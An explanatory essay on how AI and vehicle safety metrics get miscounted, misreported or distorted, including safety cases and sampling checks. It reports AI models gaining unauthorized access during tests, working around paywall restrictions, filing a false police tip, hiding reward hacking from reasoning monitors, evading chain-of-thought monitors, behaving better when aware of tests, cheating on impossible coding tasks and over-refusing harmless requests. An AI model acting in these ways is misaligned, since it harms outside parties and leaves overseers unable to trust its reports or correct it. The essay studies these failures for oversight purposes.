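Tesla has reported crashes late. Most of its cars have driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise, and crashes involving these systems also have to be reported. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), the agency opened an inquiry on August 19, 2025. Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes, although the rules generally gave it one or five days from when it received notice. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis, according to the opening notice (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

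NHTSA's questions to Tesla suggest that crashes can go unreported for many reasons. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, a letter sent in October 2025, asks about database outages and faulty communication modules in the cars. It also refers to data sources that had not identified reportable crashes as intended, and asks whether Tesla has finished reviewing its older data. In some cases, Tesla had apparently learned of a crash from an employee's comment or a data privacy request.

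A repaired data feed would naturally produce a batch of reports of old crashes. It less obviously explains the reports that arrived one at a time, though a slow search through old data could have produced those.

Some crashes may never have been reported. In an earlier version of the letter, sent in September, NHTSA lists more than 120 potentially late reports and mentions allegations that Tesla did not report crashes that customers had told it about. In the October version, NHTSA asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper, killed four people. These would be omissions if Tesla knew about the crashes and the rules covered them. But NHTSA makes no findings in either version, and neither contains evidence that Tesla delayed reports on purpose.

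Even an innocent reporting delay can create a false trend. Suppose a company's cars have 100 crashes every month, and it reports 70 on time and 30 six months late. Whenever the regulator looks, the last six months show 70 crashes each and earlier months show 100, so crashes always seem to have recently fallen by 30%.

### When a classifier does the counting

Companies that run general-purpose AI systems have a harder counting problem, because a dangerous answer doesn't leave a dented car. Let q be the true share of conversations that break the rules and r the share that the classifier flags. If it catches a share s of the real violations and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless conversations, then:

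r = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations break the rules. The classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 800 real violations and 4,995 harmless conversations, so the company reports 5,795 violations, almost six times the true number. Now suppose a software update halves the share of violations the classifier catches, to 40%. The reported number falls to 5,395, which looks like a 7% improvement.

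A company that knows s and f can correct for them:

q = (r − f) / (s − f)

With the original numbers, the formula gives the right answer of 0.1%. But if the company believes that f is 0.55% when it's really 0.5%, the formula gives 0.037%, just over a third of the true rate. When violations are rare, the company therefore needs to know the false alarm rate very precisely, which is one reason for people to check a random sample of the logs.

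Whether the figure is true also depends on what the company calls it. The company can accurately report 5,795 "conversations our classifier flagged," because running the same classifier again would give the same number, but it would be false to call them "conversations that broke our rules."

A classifier can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had not noticed earlier. After disclosing the gap, the company retroactively raised its risk rating for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". A company that counts dangerous requests with such a classifier will miss some of them, and the lower count may look like an improvement.

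### The fourth break-in

Automated searches for past incidents can miss things in the same way. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts.

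The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the incident, but the published number was too low, and Anthropic discovered this partly because an outsider was about to review the material.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

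This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance of catching all four known ones, so finding all four doesn't prove that the search catches nearly all incidents. All four also came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, so the result is even weaker evidence that the search would catch an incident of another kind.

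### When the model explains itself

Anthropic also had to correct its account of why the incidents happened. In July it had said that Claude apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, in which Claude regularly called the internet a simulation.

By September Anthropic regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers around the world use. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the rest of the transcript, and they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Researchers also restarted the model partway through the incident and made it clearer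 that the systems were real. It then acknowledged more risk of harm, but its behavior didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous.

The model's answers afterward were no more reliable. It was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. That isn't the same as lying. Studies of the model's internal workings found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state, and Anthropic found no attempt by the model to conceal what it had done. But a company that classified incidents by the model's own explanation of their cause would have recorded this one as an honest misunderstanding.

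A model's explanation can also mislead the software that checks it. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read the chain of thought and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as having no real stakes. The model's mistake would then have made the incident count too low. Training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning even harder to use as data.

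### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, claiming that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages. The tip was marked as spam, and investigators never received it.

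Anthropic found the incident on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in "detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. Detecting and reporting are separate failures. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police.

For those 72 days, any count that Anthropic kept of its models' unintended actions would have been at least one too low. The police also had a false record, because their website had logged a tip from someone who didn't exist. Their spam filtering worked this time, but the case shows how a model can add false entries to someone else's data without its developer knowing.

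The available accounts give no reason to think that Anthropic knew earlier and kept quiet. Anthropic disclosed this and other incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including some in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. It considered the real-world impact minimal. It also turned off internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior, which suggests that the monitoring had not been reliable before.

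### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can't keep up with the dangers. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's safety policy has a threshold for this risk. Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause.

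In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the wording in the private version it gave METR was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

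METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence was literally consistent with the estimate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the uncertainty. Nobody can measure research speed well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR later estimated 1.9 from benchmark scores, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 from uncertainty in the scores alone. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic did think its own estimate was probably too high, so "roughly two" might have overstated what it believed. Still, readers needed to know that the threshold was within the margin of error. This looks like an omission, and the difference in wording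 doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead.

Asking staff how much faster they work cannot replace better measurement. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be true, because experiments still have to wait for computing power and many fail. But METR had already warned, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* on an earlier report, that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

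Outsiders can't settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up its competitors. METR was allowed to say where the redactions mattered, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

Anthropic has mostly accepted METR's findings. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026) broadly agrees that progress has roughly doubled and accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. White doesn't discuss the wording of the August report. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week Cotra, who works at METR but not on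 this project, read METR's assessment and concluded the company seemed to have crossed it already.

### Which incidents companies must report

The legal duties are much stricter for cars than for general-purpose AI. The main ones are:

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | Crashes involving automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems, if serious enough | Five days after notice for the most serious crashes | $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series |
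| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| The EU's AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

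NHTSA revised its order in April 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025), and the five-day deadline comes from that revision. The order covers only vehicles, and no equivalent federal rule makes developers of general-purpose AI report incidents.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For instance, it covers a loss of control over a model if it kills or injures someone, but not if it causes only embarrassment. The false tip in Philadelphia would therefore almost certainly fall outside the definition, and so would the four break-ins, based on the published facts.

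The EU's broader definition also includes serious harm to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The reporting duty for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Separate rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them.

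In each case officials write the definition, but the company first decides whether an incident meets it. Regulators can overrule the company only if they hear about the incident some other way. NHTSA had customer complaints and a newspaper article to compare with Tesla's reports. California's emergency services office will rarely have anything similar, because an incident inside an AI company may leave no trace outside it. The public can't check either, since the law keeps individual incident reports confidential.

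A company that reports falsely can face penalties beyond those in the table. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise under a general law against falsifying records to influence an investigation, and that law would also apply to an AI developer. California's law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest estimate that turns out too low would not normally break it. The European Commission can fine a developer for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

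The deadlines share a weakness because they generally start when the company learns of the incident. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare, even though the police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. A company that barely searches its logs can report almost nothing and never be late, while a careful search would give it more incidents to report. None of the companies here is known to have avoided looking for that reason, but the rules do little to discourage it. NHTSA comes closest to addressing the problem in its letter to Tesla, where it also asks how the company would find out if its system for detecting crashes had stopped working.

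## When do accurate AI safety metrics hide a change in behavior?

An AI company could count every incident correctly, report it on time and still publish a misleading safety figure, because pressure to improve the figure can change how its model behaves or what its staff work on.

Safety metrics affect a model through training, in which developers adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) until it scores better on some measure. The model can't choose to ignore that measure the way a nurse can ignore a waiting-time target. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) points out that in this kind of training the measure is the target by definition. It mentions a program for the board game Go that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. Metrics also affect engineers, who spend their time on the mistakes that count against the company, as staff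 do in hospitals and refineries.

### A penalty on written reasoning

During training, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write code that passes certain tests might write code that recognizes those tests and prints the expected answers. Models often mention such shortcuts in their written reasoning, so developers can look for them there.

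In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model. Three things changed between its beginning and its end:

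| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| How often the reasoning used words connected with shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
| How often solutions had features associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% and the 26% are relative changes. The 36.4% is a share of the shortcuts the model took, not of all its attempts, so the model was not secretly cheating on a third of its tasks. The 61% refers to words, so it doesn't mean that the model took 61% fewer shortcuts, or even 61% fewer open ones.

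A rough calculation shows how the three fit together. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 later, a 26% rise in line with the telltale features. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 in its reasoning, and 80 of the later 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled, from 11 to 46, but mentioned ones would have fallen by only 10%, so most of the 61% fall in these words must have another explanation. The model may have used fewer of them for each shortcut, or used them less often when it considered a shortcut and didn't take it.

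A developer who judged this run by the wording would have seen a large improvement. The count was accurate and would pass the recount test, since a second search would find the same words. But the developer wanted fewer shortcuts, and there were probably more.

The count also became weaker evidence about any single attempt. Suppose the model took shortcuts in 10% of its attempts at the start and 12.6% at the end, and used the telltale words only when it took a shortcut. Then the share of attempts without those words that still involved a shortcut would have risen from 1.2% to 5%.

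Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning so that the penalty no longer applied to it, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence about the 26% rise, which ordinary training might have produced anyway. Google was also analyzing an existing run rather than a designed experiment, and features associated with shortcuts only approximate the number of shortcuts.

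The finding had some precedent. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that penalizing a model based on its written reasoning can teach it to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies in which models learned shortcuts too subtle for the AI judge checking them, or fooled the judge by impersonating it. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore miss shortcuts later.

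Hu and colleagues propose a way to use the monitor without penalizing the model. When the monitor detects a shortcut, they confine what the model learns from that attempt to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even shortcuts the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors, so it isn't clear that the method would have helped Google.

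### Is written reasoning a report?

The Gemini case looks like distorted behavior if the indicator is a count of words. But people read a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing, much as a railway manager reads an accident log. If the reasoning is the model's report on its own shortcuts, the same event is misreporting.

In the notation used for hospitals, q is the number of shortcuts the model took and r is the number it mentioned. With the rough numbers above, q rose by 26 and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose by about 35, so r fell by about 9. An honest recount of the shortcuts would not match r, so the model's reports are like an injury log from which a clerk has left out some injuries.

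As with the classifier's count, the answer depends partly on the label. "Mentions of shortcuts" would be accurate, but "shortcuts taken" would be false. The label doesn't determine whether the model's reasoning was testimony, though. The model wrote it to work on a task, not because anyone had asked for a report. Someone who mutters while working and then stops hasn't lied to anyone. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned that written reasoning doesn't always faithfully describe how a model reached its answer, so anyone who relied on it as testimony was taking a known risk.

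Misreporting does not require intent, so a company can treat the missing mentions as false entries without deciding what the model intended. This view is probably more useful for choosing a check, because the company would find the omissions by comparing the reasoning with the solutions, but not by searching the reasoning again. Similarly, clinic records can reveal injuries that an employer never logged.

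Models also differ in how well they can control what their reasoning contains. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but nobody knew that at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses every request never gives a dangerous answer. Training that rewards refusals can move a model some way toward this behavior, so that it refuses harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, a user who asks how to kill a frozen computer program may get a lecture on violence.

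*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for how this happens. When developers train a model to refuse prompt x, its chance of refusing another prompt x′ also changes, by an amount roughly proportional to K(x′, x), a measure of how similarly the model processes the two prompts. Requests for poison recipes resemble each other, so training a model to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the rest. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may resemble them too, so the model may become more likely to refuse that as well. The researchers followed three prompts while training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its chance of refusing a normal one reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. This illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often finished chatbots refuse, because it comes from one prompt and one small model partway through training.

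Instructions can have a similar effect without any training. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that work with images on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests designed to look dangerous. Qwen3-VL refused 40.3% of them when given a general safety instruction. The same instruction barely affected another model, and it did not reliably protect against the harmful requests the researchers were most concerned about. The refusal rate would be much lower for ordinary questions, but a company that tracked only harmful answers would not see any of these refusals.

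Researchers increasingly report the rates of both needless refusals and harmful answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures them together across several test sets and model families, and Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* does the same for Gemini. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several training methods on both rates. One method, R2D, made models refuse harmful requests well but often made them refuse many more harmless ones too. Another, SafeChain, led to fewer refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection.

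To rank the methods, the researchers combined the two rates into a standard score called F1:

F1 = 2h / (2h + w + m)

Here h is the number of harmful requests the model refuses, w the number of harmless ones it wrongly refuses, and m the number of harmful ones it fails to refuse. Suppose a test has 300 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. A cautious model refuses all the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, and scores 0.80. A more relaxed model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and scores 0.91.

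The F1 score depends on the mix of requests in the test, which may be very different from the mix in use. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then in every 10,000 requests the cautious model stops one more harmful answer than the relaxed one and turns away about 2,500 more harmless requests. That is far too many refusals to prevent a rude joke, but possibly not to prevent help with a biological weapon. F1 doesn't measure how serious a harmful answer is, so somebody still has to decide how much each error matters.

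The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones isn't fixed either. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) built harmless training examples from the innocent parts of harmful ones. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can suggest an attack but are everyday terms in database work. A model trained on these examples refused more harmful requests and far fewer harmless ones than a model trained on ordinary harmless examples. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed the training target. It had trained o3 to refuse harmful requests, but for GPT-5 Thinking it used a method that focuses on whether the answer is safe.

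### When a model recognizes a test

Like Volkswagen's cars, some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research reported that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they were aware of being tested.

Evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. *Why do models task game* found that one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, was more or less willing to take shortcuts depending on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 break-in, only unambiguous evidence changed the model's behavior much, which also fits this pattern.

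These findings come from a small number of models, mostly in artificial settings, and they don't establish how large the difference is in everyday use. But even a moderate difference could distort a trend. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 1% of the cases where it recognizes a test and in 5% of all other cases, including real use. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, its measured rate is 1.8%. If a later version recognizes 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.2%. The company can accurately report that unsafe behavior in its tests has fallen by a third, even though the rate with real users is still 5%.

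A model can behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to, which makes this harder to prove than Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because a model that hid its abilities would also make those risks look smaller than they are.

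### California's disengagement counts

Staff can distort a safety figure without changing the AI system. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. A disengagement was a moment when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies. Anyone could still calculate a company's miles per disengagement, but the result depended heavily on where the company drove. Suppose a company's cars disengage once every 1,000 miles downtown and once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If it drives 50,000 miles in each, it reports 55 disengagements, or one every 1,800 miles. The next year, with the same software, it drives 10,000 miles downtown and 90,000 in the suburbs.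 It now reports 19 disengagements, or one every 5,300 miles, which makes the cars seem almost three times as reliable.

The company could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before intervening. It would then log fewer disengagements, but other people on the road would bear more risk. It is hard to say whether such a log would be accurate, because honest drivers could disagree about when safety required them to take over. The totals don't show whether any company did this. A shift toward the suburbs wouldn't prove that a company was trying to look better either, because it has good reasons to start on easy roads.

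The reports also excluded private roads, other states, simulations and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. A company's safest and best-developed cars could therefore drop out of the figures as soon as they entered commercial service.

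California has since dropped its requirement that companies file disengagement reports. The state adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report total miles, certain system failures, hard braking and immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a human has to retrieve or drive it. All of these reporting requirements except the one for hard braking also apply to commercial service.

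Hard braking is now defined as losing at least 3 meters per second of speed, while slowing at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Sensors can record this, so the count no longer depends on a driver's judgment. But a company could lower the count by testing on streets with lower speed limits, or by making its cars brake slightly less hard, even when they should brake hard.

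The rule on immobilizations fills a gap, because the department had known of such incidents only from social media and news reports. It may leave a smaller gap, since a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives off unaided would apparently not count. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road but eventually completed their trips. Some of those stops might fall outside the definition, although the Assembly's paper uses the episode as an example.

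### Training that helps beyond the metric

Training on a measure can make unmeasured behavior worse, but it may improve that behavior if it teaches the model something general, such as how to recognize dangerous requests. Some hospitals saw a similar benefit when they managed their wards better to meet an emergency target.

The MOSSBench results offer some support for this. Safety training made the models refuse more of the benchmark's harmful requests, even though none of them had trained on it, so the training did generalize. It also modestly increased needless refusals, but they stayed below the 40.3% that the safety instruction produced.

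Cheating has fallen on some tests that are separate from training. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of Anthropic's model documents, compares Claude Mythos Preview with the earlier Opus 4.6 on coding problems that have no legitimate solution. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and Opus 4.6 on 45.0%. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen, without such a prompt, the rates were 13.3% for Mythos Preview and 24.0% for Opus 4.6. These results are encouraging, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that training against one measure of cheating caused the improvement. Some of the improvement could also have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested.

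Other evidence shows that training can also spread bad behavior to new tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports an experiment that trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The model's rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. In a related experiment, training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of successful cheating that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the habit to spread. Good habits might spread the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

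Repeated scoring may also teach a model to aim for the grader's approval instead of doing the task. To detect this, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught a model what its grader and another authority each prefer, then checked whose preferences it followed after different amounts of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their result with an open model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. One negative result from a course project is weak evidence about other models, but it suggests that training on scores need not produce a model that seeks them.

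Researchers still know little about which training pressures produce which habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring how much each pressure contributes to making a trait more common. The framework might help distinguish the shortcuts that the penalty encouraged in a run like Google's from those the model would have learned anyway.

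## How can a safety case guard one AI indicator against both harms?

When a company's safety case relies on a count of an AI assistant's harmful answers and that count falls, the company has to find out whether the assistant became safer, the counting got worse, or the harm moved somewhere nobody counts.

### What an indicator adds to a safety case

The method comes mostly from driverless vehicles. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, prescribes the topics a safety case must address. The standard is for machines that work without human intervention, including mining and farming vehicles, so a chatbot company could borrow the method but would not be subject to the standard.

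UL 4600 requires companies to use safety performance indicators to keep checking the safety case against data from operation. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define such an indicator as a measured number with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. A measurement of ride smoothness, though useful, is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% failure rate doesn't qualify until someone works out how good the camera has to be, given the car's other sensors.

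If the number crosses the threshold, the claim is false and engineers have to revise the argument. A single accident may not be enough to show that the claim is false. Suppose the safety case allows for one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometers. When one happens, engineers have to look at the whole fleet's record to tell whether it is the incident the case allowed for or part of a worrying trend.

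A number on the right side of the threshold proves much less than one on the wrong side. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can fail while its indicator stays within the threshold, because the indicator catches only some of the ways the claim can fail. A large safety case also contains more claims than anyone can attach indicators to. UL 4600 therefore requires companies to supplement lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes after they happen, with leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, which may give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

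When an indicator crosses its threshold, the company can fix the software, slow the vehicles down, keep them out of certain areas or ground the whole fleet. It also has to update the safety case. Engineers often call a safety case they keep revising like this a dynamic safety case. Researchers have also proposed dynamic safety cases for the most capable AI models, which probably need them more than most products do because developers update the models often and users keep asking for things nobody tested. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) goes further and proposes a digital license for each use of an AI system, which an authority could revoke after a serious incident.

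An indicator within its threshold supports its claim only if the figure is true and still represents the risk the claim is about. Misreporting can make the figure false, and distorted behavior can stop it from representing the risk. Ratiu and colleagues include something close to both conditions in their argument, as goals that the data be collected dependably and that enough indicators cover the safety case. They raise several objections to the coverage goal but none to dependable collection, because they consider it less uncertain.

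That is fairly reasonable for sensor readings that a car sends to its maker, although Tesla's late crash reports show that even this can go wrong. It is much less reasonable for an AI assistant, where a classifier has to judge whether an answer was harmful.

### One falling count, three explanations

Suppose an assistant that answers health questions has 1,000,000 conversations a month. In the first month, it gives a wrong dose of a medicine in 500 of them, and in another 200 it tells someone with symptoms of an emergency that there is no hurry. Nobody counts the overlooked emergencies. The company counts wrong doses with a classifier that catches 80% of them and, to keep things simple, never raises a false alarm, so the company reports 400.

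The next month it reports 240. Here are three things that could have happened:

| | First month | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 500 | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Share the classifier catches | 80% | 48% | 80% | 80% |
| Reported wrong doses | 400 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Wrong doses the classifier misses | 100 | 260 | 60 | 60 |
| Overlooked emergencies | 200 | 200 | 450 | 200 |
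| All harmful answers | 700 | 700 | 750 | 500 |

In case A the classifier got worse and nothing else changed. In case B the company might have trained the assistant to say less about medicines, which also made it reluctant to tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance. Case C is the improvement the company would like to announce.

A safety case for the assistant claims that it gives at most 550 wrong doses and overlooks at most 300 emergencies in every million conversations. Tests before launch support the claim about emergencies. The claim about doses has an indicator with a threshold of 440 reported wrong doses, because a classifier that catches 80% of wrong doses would report 440 out of 550. A report of 240 is well below that threshold in all three cases.

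In case A both claims are still true, but the indicator has stopped protecting the one about doses. The number of wrong doses needed to reach the threshold is:

wrong doses = threshold / catch rate

With a catch rate of 48%, this comes to about 917 wrong doses, so the assistant could give 367 more than the safety case allows before the indicator triggered an alarm. The company should therefore reopen the case even though no additional patient has been harmed.

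In case B, the claim about doses is true and its indicator works perfectly, but the claim about emergencies is false. The assistant gives 200 fewer wrong doses but overlooks 250 more emergencies, so it has become more dangerous overall unless a wrong dose is more than 1.25 times as bad as an overlooked emergency. The company should decide how to weigh the two mistakes before it sees the figures, or it will be tempted to choose a weighting that makes the month look good.

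### Finding the wrong doses that the classifier missed

To separate case A from the others, people have to reread some of the conversations that the classifier passed and label them under the same definition of a wrong dose. A random sample of 10,000 could easily fail to show which case the company is in. Even in case A, only 260 of the 999,760 passed conversations contain a wrong dose, so the sample would contain about 2.6 on average, compared with about 0.6 in cases B and C. Finding exactly one would be unsurprising in any of the three. At two minutes per conversation, reading the sample would take about 333 hours, or roughly two people's full-time work for a month.

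It can do better by using the classifier's scores. A classifier typically gives each conversation a score for how likely it is to be harmful and flags those above a cutoff. Many of the wrong doses that it misses will probably have scores just below the cutoff, so reviewers should read more conversations there. Suppose the missed wrong doses in case A are spread like this:

| Score | Conversations the classifier passed | Wrong doses among them | Conversations sampled | Wrong doses the sample would contain on average |
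|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cutoff | 10,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Middling | 90,000 | 40 | 3,000 | 1.3 |
| Low | 899,760 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.04 |

The reviewers still read 10,000 conversations, but they now find about 100 wrong doses. They can't simply scale that up to the whole million, because they deliberately looked where wrong doses were common. Each one has to count for the number of conversations that the sampled conversation represents. If a score band contains N conversations, and reviewers read n of them and find x wrong doses, the estimate for that band is:

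missed wrong doses = x × N / n

The reviewers then add up the bands to estimate how many wrong doses the classifier missed. Each wrong dose they find just below the cutoff counts as 2, each one in the middle band as 30 and each one in the low band as about 450. If they find 100, 1 and 0, they estimate 230 missed wrong doses. Adding the 240 that the classifier caught gives 470 in total and a catch rate of 51%, close to the true 48%. In cases B and C, if missed wrong doses were spread across the bands in the same proportions, the reviewers would find only about 23 just below the cutoff, and chance alone would almost never raise that to 100.

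The weakness is the low band, where the reviewers read only 2,000 of nearly 900,000 conversations. Even if they find no wrong doses, the band could contain about 1,350 at the usual 95% bound. Suppose the catch rate fell because users started asking about drugs by slang names that the classifier doesn't recognize. The 160 additional misses might then all have low scores. If so, there would be a 70% chance that the sample contained none of them, and the reviewers would see roughly what they saw the month before and conclude that the classifier was fine.

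So the company also needs a way to find harmful conversations that doesn't depend on this classifier's scores. It could read every conversation that a user complained about, or run a second classifier, built differently, and read the conversations that only the second one flags. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may well miss the same conversations, so complaints are probably the better check on slang, even though most people who get a wrong dose won't know it.

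### Finding the harm that nobody counted

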